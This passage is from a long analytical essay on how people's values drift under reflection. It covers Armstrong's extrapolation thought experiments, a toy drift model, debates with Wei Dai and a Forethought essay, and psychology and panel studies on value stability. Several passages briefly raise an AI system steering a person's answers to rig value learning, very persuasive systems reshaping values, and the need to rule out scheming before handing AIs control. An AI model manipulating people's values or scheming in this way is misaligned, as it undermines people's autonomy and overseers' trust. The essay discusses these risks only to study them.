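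Yudkowsky expects extrapolation to bring different people closer together, since some of their disagreements rest on factual mistakes or poor thinking. *CEV*, a forum post on coherence and extrapolation, argues that agreement gets harder the further the extrapolation goes, because people's abstract ideals of who they want to be differ so widely. It favors finding what people's wishes have in common first and then extrapolating. That order would give everyone the same starting point, but it would not prevent their wishes from diverging during extrapolation.

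### Seven steps to a world without life

In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Armstrong (2013) uses a story about successive versions of himself to explain why he wouldn't trust even his own extrapolated volition. The first Armstrong wants to value other people more. The second makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and begins to care more about animals. The third can't see why humans should come first, so he cares equally about all sentient creatures. The fourth finds sentience hard to define and extends his concern to all living things. Life is hard to define too (are viruses alive?), so the fifth decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty. The sixth finds beauty in everything and values everything. The seventh is distressed that animals eat each other and damage valuable rocks, so he decides to destroy all life and preserve the remaining objects in a world where nothing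 changes.

Armstrong imagines the objection that these are the values he would reach by a path he wants to follow. He answers that, now he knows where the path leads, he wants to follow a different one. He might choose to be less altruistic, to leave his own motives alone, or even to avoid learning more. He also gives the seventh Armstrong's values no credit for having grown out of his own, because torture could probably make him accept any values, and those would have grown out of his own too.

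Yudkowsky replied in the comments with a story in which he shows the sequence to a young AI as an example of how extrapolation shouldn't work. The AI asks which step was the first forbidden and what general rule forbids it. Another reader continued the story by asking the AI to make him a little smarter so he could answer. The AI agreed, if he could first give a general rule for telling which upgrades were safe.

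Readers disagreed about which step was the mistake. One chose the first, because "more altruism" is too vague an aim to preserve anybody's values. Another chose the last, because the earlier steps at least had some reasons behind them. Several thought the reasoning was bad, because the lack of a sharp line between living and non-living things doesn't mean that a virus matters as much as a dog. If each Armstrong were really wiser than the one before, he should have noticed this. Armstrong replied to one objection that readers could substitute their own example of drift, and he claimed only that such drift was possible. That claim is enough to defeat any argument that an endpoint must be acceptable because the person approved every step towards it.

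Lukas Gloor, who later wrote about choosing how to reflect, thought the first Armstrong had no right to reject the seventh's values just because they looked absurd to him. The story reminded Gloor of an 18th-century white man who refuses rights to black people because women would be next. Gloor also thought the first Armstrong's own values might have implications he would find even stranger. He agreed that something had gone wrong in the sequence, but he based this on the reasoning at each step, not on the values it ended with.

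But somebody has to do the judging. One commenter suggested that the first Armstrong should approve the second before the process continued. If each version approves only its immediate successor, the whole sequence can still happen, but if the first version must approve the final result in advance, a committed racist will never approve a version of himself that isn't racist. Another commenter saw both problems and proposed, as a compromise, that a person could move only two or three steps from his present values before deciding whether to allow more.

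### Stopping where the current self is content

In 2018 Armstrong gave the general argument behind the story in *Values determined by “stopping” properties*. He accepts that a system has to extrapolate people's current values, because those are incomplete and experience changes them. The extrapolation also has to stop somewhere. The obvious rule, stopping when the current self sees no need for further change, could end at almost any values, because a self could be content with almost any values. Armstrong mentions "lotus-eaters", who have followed hedonism into a stupor they don't want to leave, and digital copies of people who strip out their own identities under competitive pressure until nobody remains to object.

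Armstrong calls this kind of stopping rule *local*, because it depends only on the state the process has reached, not on where it started or how it got there. Such a rule doesn't limit how far a person's values can drift, and even very weak pressure can move them a long way.

Armstrong illustrates this with a game in which two players undercut each other. Both start with the number 1,000 and take turns changing their numbers, thinking only about the next payment. Each is paid the lower of the two numbers in euros, and a player whose number is strictly lower gets 2 euros extra. In Armstrong's wording, the player with the higher number receives that number, but that player could then gain by raising it again, so the payoffs given here fit the descent he describes better.

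| After this many moves | The two numbers | The two payments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 and 1,000 | 1,000 and 1,000 |
| 1 | 999 and 1,000 | 1,001 and 999 |
| 2 | 999 and 998 | 998 and 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 2 |

Each move earns the player who makes it 1 euro more than staying put. After 1,000 moves, the two players' combined total has fallen from 2,000 euros to 2. They stop only because neither can gain by moving again. If they had started at a million, they would have fallen a thousand times as far.

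The players needn't be short-sighted for this to happen. *Go hungry with Almost Free Lunches* analyses a similar game and proves that its only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone, is for both to name £0.00. But the damage comes from two rivals undercutting each other, and a single person with fixed goals would never undercut herself. The game shows that a local stopping rule permits unlimited movement, but we need the Mahatma story to see how one person could move so far. Her successive selves have different goals, so each can approve a change that the first would have refused.

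Mistakes make the problem worse. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* points out that a morality that judges itself is stable once it has removed whatever disturbed it. Suppose someone wants to preserve traditional cultures and also to protect individual freedom. Balancing the two takes constant care. If she ever carelessly drops one, her views become much easier to keep consistent, and she has little reason to adopt it again.

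Small risks of this kind build up. Suppose a person starts with ten priorities, has a 1 in 200 chance of dropping each one in any round of reflection, and never takes one back. Each priority has about a 13 per cent chance of surviving 400 rounds (0.995 to the power 400), so on average she keeps one or two of the ten. She might well feel more certain of her values than when she began, because fewer of them conflict.

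One critic of Armstrong's argument said that a future that alternated forever between lotus-eaters and people without identities would be about as bad as either one, even though it never settled, so settling isn't the problem. The critic has a point, since people object to these futures because of what they contain. But Armstrong's argument depends only on the weaker claim that when values settle, this is no evidence that they are good or close to where they started.

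### What an anchor does to drift

A simple model separates random drift, steady pushes and anchors. It is only an illustration, and none of its numbers comes from data. Let *x*(*t*) be a person's position after *t* rounds of reflection, on a single scale where she starts at 0. Then

*x*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *k*) *x*(*t*) + *b* + noise,

where the noise is a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, such as the effect of whichever book she happened to read. The number *b* is a steady push in one direction. The number *k* is the strength of the anchor, the share of her distance from the start that she gives back each round.

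| Anchor *k* | Push *b* | Average position after 400 rounds | Spread (standard deviation) | Chance of ending within 10 of the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 38% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 40 | 20 | 6% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 9.8 | 7.1 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 | over 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 2.3 | over 99% |

The last column assumes that the noise follows a normal distribution. Without an anchor, the spread is √400 = 20, as for the random walker near the beginning, and it keeps growing. With an anchor it settles at

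1 / √(1 − (1 − *k*)²),

which is about 2.3 when *k* is 0.1. The average position settles at *b*/*k*, so the push that moved the unanchored person 40 units moves the anchored one by only 1.

The push of 0.1 is much smaller than the noise, and she would be unlikely to notice it in any single round. Suppose all of it comes from outside, say from a video service that selects what she watches. Removing it takes her from the second row of the table to the first. She is then much more likely to stay near her starting point, but 62 per cent of the time she still ends more than 10 units away. So removing outside pressure isn't enough to keep her close to where she started. The hypothesis also requires something in reflection, or in the person, that acts as *k* does.

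Part of *b* may also come from inside. A commenter on Armstrong's schema observed that most people in the West no longer honour their ancestors as earlier generations did. The commenter thought the practice fits well enough with people's other values, but that they dropped it because it is burdensome and ancestors don't complain when it stops. A value that is always a little more burdensome than a person's other values could steadily weaken without anyone outside trying to weaken it.

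An anchor has the effect shown in the table only if it pulls towards the original starting point. Someone who compares herself only with who she was last month may keep each change small, but 400 changes of up to 1 unit can take her as far as 400 units from where she started. The seven Armstrongs had this problem because each compared himself only with the version before him.

### Armstrong's three remedies

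In his stopping-rule post, Armstrong offers three ways to limit drift. The first is to penalise the process for moving far from where it started, as *k* does in the model. He admits that nobody has properly defined the starting point, but thinks people can still recognise large differences. An agent that only wants paperclips is very far from human values, one that only wants money is quite far, and recognisable humans doing recognisably human things are much closer.

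A commenter showed why even this is harder than it sounds. Suppose a man values one unit of human flourishing as much as 100,000 units of simple pleasure. If pleasure is a thousand times cheaper to produce, he spends all his money on flourishing, but if it is a million times cheaper, he spends it all on pleasure. His values are the same in both cases, so a penalty based on how unfamiliar the resulting world looks would punish him for a change in prices.

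The second remedy is to stop any agent involved in the process from rigging it. For example, an AI system that learns what to do by questioning a person must not be able to gain by steering her answers. Armstrong calls this a partial measure because it turns a targeted process into a random walk. In the model, it sets the system's contribution to *b* to zero and leaves *k* unchanged.

The third remedy restricts the methods, for example by forbidding coercion or allowing only relaxed conversation. Armstrong doubts it for two reasons. First, anyone who could define "coercion" and "relaxed conversation" precisely enough for a machine would already be close to solving the original problem. Second, limits that work between humans may not work on AI systems. People can't easily change each other's deepest values by talking, but a far more capable system might be able to, and then even a method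 that looks harmless would not protect anyone. Armstrong therefore relies mostly on the first two remedies.

A reader of Armstrong's earlier schema suggested another safeguard, that resolving a conflict should never make a person's morality simpler. Armstrong recalled having proposed something similar. The rule would protect the woman torn between traditional cultures and individual freedom. But another reader described a man who has one set of moral rules for people of one race and another for people of a different race. Replacing them with one set for everybody would make his morality more consistent but also simpler, so the safeguard would count against the change.

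### Building a goal from present preferences

In 2018 and 2019 Armstrong sketched ways to combine one person's conflicting preferences into a single utility function that an AI system could pursue. He aimed for something adequate rather than ideal. In the 2018 sketch, each of the person's values has a weight from 0 to 100, and a score from −1 to 1 for how far it opposes or supports each possible goal. To find how much a goal counts, the system multiplies each value's weight by its score for that goal and adds up the results.

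Armstrong's example is a man who likes bacon and wants to stay slim. Suppose his liking for bacon has a weight of 60, his wish to stay slim has a weight of 40, and each fully supports its own goal. If he also believes, with a weight of 30, that he shouldn't worry about his figure, slimness counts for 40 − 30 = 10. If that third value had a weight of 70, slimness would count for 0 rather than −30, because not worrying about one's figure is different from wanting to be fat.

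The man may have no view yet about liposuction. A description that begins by calling it a way for lazy people to cheat might turn him against it, while one that praises its efficiency might not, so a system that chose the description could determine his opinion. Armstrong uses the second remedy. The system averages over only those possible futures in which the man forms an opinion without undue influence from the system. If he would oppose liposuction with a weight of 40 in half of those futures and not at all in the other half, his opposition gets a weight of 20. The system can no longer serve its own purposes by selecting the material, but the average hides that the man's own reflection could have gone either way.

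The 2019 version ties the result more closely to the starting point, as in the first remedy. It counts the judgements a person makes in situations that are real or only slightly different from his life, such as whether he would have wanted sushi if he had walked past the restaurant. It doesn't directly count what he would think if he were vastly better informed and quicker, because that situation is too unusual. But if he now wishes his values were more like the ones Yudkowsky's procedure would produce, that wish counts as one of his present meta-preferences.

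Strongly held meta-preferences can also change the method of combination, so how firmly the process is tied to the person's starting values depends on what the person wants. But once the process has finished, the result is meant to stay fixed. Armstrong expects events to push an agent with inconsistent goals towards a consistent utility function sooner or later, and he would rather start with an adequate one than let the agent drift until it settles. The plan to fix the result helps explain why some of his readers worried about stopping the process too early.

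### Should anyone want to stay close?

Yudkowsky asked whether people in the past should have a veto over the future. He imagined showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Abolitionists might be glad to see slavery gone, but most would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led there. He thought any future, however good, would contain something that horrified people today. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", someone tolerant and broad-minded who would look at the extrapolated outcome and either approve or reject it. Such a judge constrains the outcome less than a penalty for distance does, since she can refuse an outcome but can't pull it closer to what she likes. An abolitionist from 1800 would still have been a poor choice for the role, because she might have rejected the America of 2000 over interracial marriage.

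A moral realist can make a similar complaint about Armstrong's remedies. If there are moral truths, many people would like to reach them even if they are far from current values. Armstrong replies that finding a moral truth is then just another local stopping rule. Some realists even expect the truth to horrify people now, and he is reluctant to pursue an unknown outcome on those terms. He argues that if the outcome is good, people should already be able to tell that it is at least acceptable. The realist should either show this or let him tie the process to current values anyway, which should change little if the outcome really is good.

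The last step works only if the correct view is close to where a person starts. Suppose it is 40 units away, and the push of 0.1 in the model comes from good evidence. Without an anchor, she reaches the correct view after 400 rounds on average. With *k* at 0.1, she settles about 1 unit from where she began. The anchor holds her back equally whether the push comes from good evidence or from an advertiser. To protect her only from the advertiser, it would have to give way to good reasons, and someone would have to decide which reasons are good.

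In a comment on the 2013 story, Armstrong wrote that if ten trillion moral starting points led to a thousand different endpoints, moral realism would be wrong and the process would be flawed too. Another reader wondered why it would be flawed, since most processes that search for a best answer have far fewer endpoints than starting points. The reader seems right. A small number of endpoints shows that the process strongly influences the outcome, but it could do so by correcting errors or by destroying values.

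Wei Dai objected to the synthesis proposals because he was uncertain which moral theory, if any, is true. If classical utilitarianism is true, a system built from ordinary people's preferences might devote only a small part of the universe's resources to what that theory recommends, which he would consider terrible. He wanted to avoid plans that assume an answer, and he feared that competition to build powerful AI would lead people to lock in their values before they understood how to do philosophy well. He had a small hope that a method of doing philosophy would one day seem clearly right to most philosophically sophisticated people, as the methods of mathematics and science now do.

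Armstrong said he would defer to any moral theory backed by compelling reasons, but he thought this very unlikely and asked realists to define their terms and prove their claims. If strong evidence did appear, the system could include it or tell people about it, and their preferences would then reflect it. Telling people would work only if they were willing to listen. When Wei Dai pointed out that many people have terrible meta-preferences, Armstrong answered that in those cases he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. This seems sensible for a kind man with a bad theory, but it leaves the designer to decide whose meta-preferences are bad.

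Delay matters more if locked-in values don't wear away by themselves, and Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that they needn't. An advanced AI system could store its values in many places and use digital error correction, which makes accidental changes extremely unlikely even over millions of years. On this view, a mistake in the starting values could last about as long as the civilisation that made it.

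Bentham's Bulldog (2026) takes the case against anchoring much further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay Forethought published in June 2026. It argues that people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions, and that these systems should change their values in response to moral argument. One reason is the moral blindness of past societies, which Gloor also cites. If there are moral facts, a very capable and conscientious system seems more likely than people to find and act on them. If there are none, the system should seek a compromise among the theories people would hold after ideal reflection. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that this compromise would achieve less than a tenth of the value of the best possible world, and that a future guided by no particular moral view would achieve less than a tenth of the compromise's value.

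The essay answers the fear of alien values by arguing that values must either stay roughly the same over very long periods or drift. Keeping them the same would require a lock-in as frightening as if the ancient Egyptians had imposed their values on every later society. If values will drift anyway, it is better that they drift through careful reflection than through competition, which favours whatever values spread most efficiently. This is a good argument against expecting today's values to survive by default. But the model includes a case between these two, in which values are harder to abandon but not locked in. With *k* at 0.01 and a steady push, values move by about 10 units on average and then roughly hold, whereas unanchored values would have moved 40 and kept going.

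Bentham's Bulldog considers keeping some values while others change, and proposes a division of space like the one between common-sense people and total utilitarians. Humans would run the solar system by something like their current values, and reflective AI systems would decide how to use resources further away. If those distant systems concluded that a vast population justified some suffering, this arrangement wouldn't satisfy someone whose first priority is that nobody anywhere should suffer.

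The essay also accepts part of Armstrong's point, since it doesn't treat just any amount of reflection as enough to justify handing control to an AI system. Before the handover, people should have strong evidence that the system isn't scheming, and it should have shown good judgement in lower-stakes work such as running a company. Its goals should be stable enough to change only for good reasons. The essay suggests testing its skill at philosophy by surveying professional philosophers on whether it reasons better than the best humans. Those philosophers would be judging by today's standards. The survey would itself act as an anchor if they passed only systems whose conclusions they could follow. If they passed systems whose conclusions they couldn't follow, they would have little protection against a very persuasive system in the position of the seventh Armstrong.

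## Experiments that ask people to justify their values

Psychologists have run small-scale experiments that measure people's values before and after they reflect, which nobody did for any of the reasoners discussed so far. They ask people, mostly students, about a value or a moral decision, have them think about their reasons for it, and then ask about it again. The reflection is far shorter than anything Gloor or Yudkowsky had in mind.

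### Listing reasons for a value

Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, tested the idea that values are truisms, beliefs that almost everyone shares and hardly anyone questions. A woman who has never had to defend honesty may have no arguments for it. If asked for some, she has to make them up on the spot, and they could change how much she thinks honesty matters. If she already knew why she valued honesty, she would only be repeating her reasons, so her view should stay the same.

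Maio and Olson ran three experiments, with 77, 138 and 144 students. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, a systematic review by Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022), describes the design. Students rated the importance of "self-transcendence" values, which concern the welfare of others and include equality and helpfulness. Some then wrote why these values were important or unimportant to them, while the others wrote why they liked or disliked various drinks. Everybody then rated the values again. The drinks task was a control, needed because people rarely give exactly the same ratings twice and because writing reasons for anything might affect how they answer.

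The students' values changed because they analysed their reasons for holding them. In the second experiment, this happened only when the experimenters hadn't given the students arguments for their values beforehand. We would expect this if the values changed because the students had no arguments ready.

Russo and colleagues report that the ratings went up. In their own summary of the experiments, Maio and Olson claim only that the values changed, and their hypothesis doesn't predict a direction. A student may decide that equality matters more after thinking of three good arguments for it, or less after failing to think of any.

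Russo and colleagues reviewed 25 experiments that tried to change values, including these three, and found that the effects were small to medium on average where the experimenters reported their size. By the usual convention, a medium effect is a gap of half a standard deviation between two groups' averages, which means the average person in the higher group scores above about 69 per cent of the lower group.

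A general rise in ratings can leave people's priorities unchanged. Suppose a student rates honesty at 6.0, ambition at 5.8 and equality at 5.5. If honesty and equality each rise by 0.2, her ranking stays the same, but if they each rise by 0.4, equality overtakes ambition. Maio and Olson measured only the self-transcendence values, so their ratings can't show whether those values overtook any others.

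Maio and Olson think people can hold a value deeply without having arguments for it. *The Use of Social Values* (Frost, 2006), a doctoral thesis that Maio co-supervised, explains their reasoning. In their view, a value gets its importance from strong feelings and from memories of having acted on it, and people don't build up arguments because nobody around them disputes the value. Frost cites the psychologist Milton Rokeach's observation that adults teach children values in an all-or-nothing way and don't, for example, tell a child to be a little bit honest.

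If this is right, asking for reasons bypasses most of what supports the value. The new rating may then reflect what the student cares about less accurately, rather than show that she cares about something different. In Maio and Olson's third experiment, ratings made after the analysis predicted related attitudes less well than ratings made before it among "high self-monitors", people who adjust how they come across to suit their company. At least part of the change in these students' ratings was probably noise. The other students' ratings didn't become less predictive, so their change looks more like a real one.

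In the second experiment, the experimenters supplied the supporting arguments that anchored students' ratings. A student whose rating didn't change may have found those arguments convincing, or may just have copied them out when asked for reasons. People can also anchor a value with arguments of their own. Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003), in *The vulnerability of values to attack*, found that participants who had first generated their own support for equality were harder to talk out of it. Giving reasons for a value for the first time may therefore change it, and may also make it harder to change again.

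### Weighing reasons about a dilemma

Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, asked people to choose between two options in dilemmas. Participants then examined reasons for the option they had chosen, for the other option, or for both. Stanley and colleagues concluded that reasons don't often lead people to revise such decisions.

Ahmadi reports a similar experiment and result in *اثرناپذیري تصمیم هاي اخلاقی از دلیل هاي منطقی*, a paper in Persian. Participants chose an option, evaluated reasons on both sides and chose again. Few changed their decision, and the first choice explained much of the variation in the final one. Participants also rated the reasons for their own option more highly than the reasons against it.

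Bias could explain that last finding, but so could people choosing the option whose supporting reasons they already found stronger. An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by asking people to rate the reasons before they know which dilemma the reasons apply to, then checking whether the ratings shift once they have taken a side.

People who repeat a decision may also have become less certain of it. A man who was certain that he should report his brother to the police might read the case against it and still say that he would report him, but now have doubts. A record of his two decisions would miss those doubts, which could matter a great deal if he goes on reflecting.

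People sometimes keep a moral verdict even when they admit that they have no reasons for it. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt made this pattern, called moral dumbfounding, well known in 2001. The cases typically involve someone breaking a taboo without harming anyone, such as a family eating its dog after a car has killed it. Many psychologists and philosophers have taken dumbfounding as evidence that feelings produce moral judgements and reasons come afterwards. In *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019) defend an alternative in which reasons play a part. In any case, failing to state a reason during an interview is weak evidence that a person has none.

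Maio and Olson's students changed their ratings when they lacked arguments, but dumbfounded people, who also lack arguments, seem to do the opposite and keep their verdicts.

### How ratings can move while verdicts stay put

Part of the difference comes from how the experimenters measured change. Suppose people's leanings on a dilemma are spread evenly along a scale from −10 to 10, and anyone above zero picks option A while anyone below zero picks option B. Each person then reads the case for the side they rejected and moves one point towards that side. Only the 10 per cent who started within a point of zero change their decision. An experimenter who asked for ratings would report that reasons affected everyone, while one who asked for decisions would report that reasons rarely change minds.

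If people also read the case for their own side and it moves them back by the same amount, nobody switches. If they find their own side's case more impressive, as Ahmadi's participants did, they might end up further from switching than they began.

People may also change their decisions without any new reasons. Suppose, as an invented example, that 8 in 100 people switch after reading only opposing reasons, and 5 in 100 switch after reading only supporting ones. Arguments for what people already thought presumably didn't cause the 5 to switch, so the direction of the reasons explains only the difference of 3 in 100.

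The source of the reasons also differed. Maio and Olson's students had to produce their own, while Stanley and colleagues gave participants a set to examine. People can look for flaws in an argument against their decision, but they are less likely to do this with an argument they have just written. Because the experiments also differed in what the reasons were about, we can't tell from them how much the source matters. A cleaner test would ask people for their own reasons on a dilemma and supply ready-made reasons for an abstract value.

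The difference most relevant to where reflection ends is between abstract values and particular cases. A person can change her rating of "Equality is important" without committing herself to act differently, because the statement doesn't specify what equality requires or what people may have to give up for it. Changing her mind about a particular case, such as whether to report her brother, would require her to act differently.

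*Applying the Value of Equality Unequally* (Maio, Hahn and colleagues, 2009) shows how loosely an abstract value can be tied to conduct. In four experiments, participants allocated points to members of different groups. They did so more equally after thinking about a typical example of equality than after thinking about an unusual one or doing a task that simply brought the value to mind. For instance, thinking about an employer who refuses to hire women, a typical case, would probably do more to make someone share fairly than thinking about one who refuses to hire left-handed people, though both employers violate equality.

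People's ratings of their values can also depend on the situation. Russo and colleagues describe an online experiment by Howes and Gifford in which protecting the environment conflicted with economic gain. Participants rated both values in several versions of the situation, which differed, for example, in how soon the profit or the damage would come. Their ratings changed with the version, except among people who thought the two values equally important. This is surprising, because one would expect those people to be the easiest to sway. Unlike the others, they may have already thought about the conflict.

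These results support the earlier suggestion that a record of someone's priorities needs to include test cases as well as a ranked list. With only the list, someone could seem to have changed her values when she had only pictured a different example.

### A single counterexample

Argument sometimes changes people's moral beliefs. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, report two experiments with people who strongly endorsed a utilitarian principle. Participants considered a dilemma in which an overwhelming majority judged it wrong to do what would produce the most good. A well-known dilemma of this kind is whether a surgeon should kill a healthy visitor to save five patients with his organs. Participants' judgment of the dilemma contradicted their principle, and they revised their belief in the principle, a change that persisted.

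This is a small example of reflective equilibrium in which the principle gave way to the judgement. A committed utilitarian might have kept the principle and concluded that her reaction to the case was a mistake. Someone might also revise the principle without abandoning it. She might still believe in saving as many lives as possible, but add that one mustn't kill a person who would otherwise be safe. That would be a refinement in London and Mohseni's sense, and it would leave her close to her starting values if she had always cared about both saving lives and not killing.

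So how far such a person has moved depends on what she wrote down first. She has moved if she recorded "always save the most lives" as her top priority, but she may not have moved at all if she recorded her verdicts on a dozen cases, including one like the surgeon's.

The three lines of research fit together fairly well if people hold their verdicts on particular cases more firmly than their principles or abstract values. Reasons seldom change such verdicts, a verdict can lead someone to abandon a principle, and people's ratings of abstract values shift when they try to explain them. On this reading, reflection would end near a person's starting verdicts, though possibly far from her starting principles.

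Rehren (2020), a thesis from Duke University, compares how stable people's moral judgements are over time, using dilemmas in which someone sacrifices one person to help others, and items from two general questionnaires about morality. The different types of judgement were about equally stable on three measures, so verdicts on dilemmas don't seem to be more durable in general. If they have an advantage, it appears only when they conflict with a principle or when somebody argues against them.

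Horne and his co-authors also chose which case participants saw, and a different case could have strengthened the same principle. In one such case, a doctor has enough medicine to cure either one patient with a severe infection or five with mild ones, and all six will die without it. Someone who saw that case first might have become more confident in the principle and then resisted the counterexample. To test for path dependence, an experimenter would need to give everyone both cases, vary the order, and compare their final views.

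An experimenter who picks the surgeon's case because it reliably changes people's answers is putting outside optimisation pressure on them, even if a philosophy teacher could use the same case to help students reason better.

### Asking for reasons can favour some values

Asking people to justify their choices may push them in a particular direction even if nobody has selected arguments for them to consider. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* reports that Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski found that when people thought about the reasons for their choices, their verdicts depended more on moral norms, such as a rule against killing. The researchers didn't control what reasons participants thought of, so it isn't clear whether thinking about norms or thinking about consequences produced the effect.

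Frost found something similar. In one experiment, people's decisions depended partly on consequences unrelated to the values at stake, such as what an option would cost them. In another, with a similar scenario, these consequences influenced decisions less when participants had to explain themselves and reasoned from principles.

One possible explanation is that some motives are easier to defend to other people. "I promised" sounds better than "it would have cost me £200". Self-transcendence values also sound good, which may help explain why students who had to give reasons came to rate them higher. In the drift model from the previous section, this would be a small steady push, *b*. It would come from the form of the reflection, so removing advertisers and manipulative AI systems wouldn't remove it. Someone who always reflected by writing justifications for an imagined reader might therefore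 end up with different values from someone who reflected by picturing how each choice would turn out.

Giving reasons for a value can affect what people do as well as what they write. *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior* (Maio, Olson and colleagues, 2001) reports two experiments in which thinking of reasons for a value made people more likely to act on it than simply having the value in mind did. Having a value in mind can have very little effect. Frost recalls a 1973 experiment in which theology students, on their way to another building to give a short talk, passed someone who seemed ill. Of those who were on time, 63 per cent stopped to help, compared with 10 per cent of those who were already late. It made no difference whether the talk was about the Good Samaritan. If reasons narrow the gap between what people value and what they do, listing them may bring people's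 conduct closer to their recorded priorities even while it shifts their ratings.

### From one session to an endpoint

The long-run effect of a session depends on what happens to the shift afterwards. Suppose Ana thinks she owes strangers 20 per cent of her spare income, that listing reasons once raises this to 20.5 per cent, and that she does the exercise 100 times.

| What happens to the shifts | Ana's view after 100 sessions |
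| --- | --- |
| All are upwards and all last | 70 |
| All last, but each is equally likely to be up or down | Typically about 5 points from 20 |
| All are upwards, but half of her total movement fades before each new session | 21 |
| All are upwards and all last, but each is half the size of the one before | 21 |

The first session is the same in every row. Using the 10-point tolerance, Ana ends far from her starting values in the first row and usually stays close to them in the others. One might expect the last row if she builds up arguments as she goes and her values become harder to change.

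Few experiments help to choose between these possibilities. Of the 14 articles that Russo and colleagues reviewed, only two let them assess whether a change lasted. In one, students spent about half an hour on tasks designed to make them care more about other people, including writing an essay to persuade a panel that benevolence matters. The effect was still present four weeks later. Because the experimenters chose every task to push in one direction, this result shows that the effects of steering can last but provides little evidence about unguided reflection.

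The other study, by Hirose in Japan, came closer to Brandt's idea of picturing the relevant facts vividly. Participants imagined how they would feel if they achieved each of their values and rated how pleasant it would be. Immediately afterwards, they rated their values as more important than before. After three months, the increase remained for only three values: protecting the environment, social justice and social order. Russo and colleagues suspect that political debate in Japan had reinforced the last two in the meantime. Gloor could imagine a person reflecting while the outside world stands still, but researchers can't keep outside events from influencing participants for three months.

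Experiments in which nothing changed may also be more common than the published record suggests, since journals are less likely to print them. Most of the participants were undergraduates, many of whom were probably defending these values for the first time. The same exercise might have much less effect on a judge or a priest, who has spent decades giving reasons.

A session can also have effects that its final questionnaire misses. A student may notice during the session that her belief in equality doesn't fit how she treats her younger brother, give the same rating as before, and change her mind two years later because of that conflict. *Value incoherence precedes value change*, a study of children and adolescents in several cultures, found that changes in values tend to follow incoherence among those values.

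## How values change over the years in panels and among philosophers

A laboratory session is too short to show where ten years of thinking would take someone. Panel studies come closer, because researchers give the same people the same questionnaire again after several years. But panel members aren't following a plan of reflection. Some of them think about their values, and they also marry, lose jobs, watch the news and grow older, so changes in their answers may have causes other than reflection.

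### Three kinds of stability

Many of these studies use a list of ten basic values by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Benevolence is concern for the people one knows, and universalism is concern for everybody and for nature. Schwartz arranges the ten in a circle, where neighbours such as conformity and tradition tend to go together and opposites such as stimulation and security tend to conflict.

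Researchers mean several things when they call values stable. *Rank-order stability* means that people keep their places relative to each other, so that whoever cared most about security still does. It is usually measured by a correlation, which is 1 if the places stay the same and 0 if the old ratings don't help predict the new ones. *Mean-level change* is a shift in the group's average. *Profile stability* means that a person's ranking of the ten values stays the same. *Sixteen going on sixty-six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) applied all three measures to Americans' personalities over 50 years, along with a measure of how much each individual changed.

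These measures can give opposite results. Suppose everyone in a town rates stimulation three points above security. Ten years later, they have all raised security by two points and lowered stimulation by two. The correlation for each value is 1, yet everyone now ranks security above stimulation. Or suppose three friends rate benevolence at 5.8, 5.5 and 5.2, and achievement at 4. If the benevolence ratings later become 5.2, 5.5 and 5.8, the correlation for benevolence is −1, though all three still rate benevolence above achievement.

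Closeness is measured against a person's own earlier priorities, so profile stability is the most directly relevant measure. Mean-level change gives a minimum for how far people moved, because if a group's average rating rises by half a point, its members must have moved by at least half a point on average. Rank-order stability is the least informative of the three here, but its figures are the easiest to find.

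### What the panels found

In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues gave 270 people aged 20 to 28 a values questionnaire three times, four years apart. The correlations between people's earlier and later scores on the ten values averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four.

We can turn a correlation *r* into a rough amount of movement. If the group's average and spread stay the same, the standard deviation of individual changes is

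√(2(1 − *r*))

times the standard deviation of the ratings. With *r* at 0.69, that is 0.79. If the changes follow a normal distribution, about half the group moved by more than half a standard deviation in four years, which psychologists would call a medium-sized change. But some of that movement is noise in the answers. If the same people's answers would correlate at only 0.8 after a few days, the correlation between their underlying values is 0.69/0.8, or 0.86, and about a third of them moved that far.

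Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed a national sample of 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years. They describe people's value priorities as highly stable, except that the stability of women's conservation values (security, conformity and tradition) peaked at age 50 and then declined. The website Sociotype's *How Your Values Change Over a Lifetime* gives the correlations as 0.58 to 0.60 and describes them as leaving substantial room for change. The site's figure for the Vecchione study doesn't match that study's abstract, so this one needs some caution too. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.59 would mean nearly six in ten people moved by more than half a standard deviation, before allowing for noise. So "highly stable" may fairly describe how people compare with each other even if many individuals' values changed considerably.

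Sociotype also reports a study of two German panels, covering more than 25 years, which concluded that adults' values are not stable over their lives.

Figures for profile stability are harder to find. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* reports an average of 0.66 for teenagers' overall profiles and 0.45 for their distinctive profiles, which leave out whatever is typical of the whole group. Most people rank values in a broadly similar way, usually with benevolence near the top and power near the bottom. A girl's ranking at 18 will therefore resemble both her own ranking at 15 and a stranger's to some extent, even if nothing peculiar to her has lasted. To show that people end near the values they started from, a study would have to show that they end nearer to their own starting priorities than to somebody else's.

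### Lasting change and passing wobble

Someone whose answers differ after four years may have changed her values, or her answers may vary around a stable position. Comparing answers over shorter and longer intervals helps to distinguish the two. Lasting changes accumulate, so the correlation between people's first and later answers should keep falling as the years pass. Temporary variation should lower the correlation about as much after a week as after a year.

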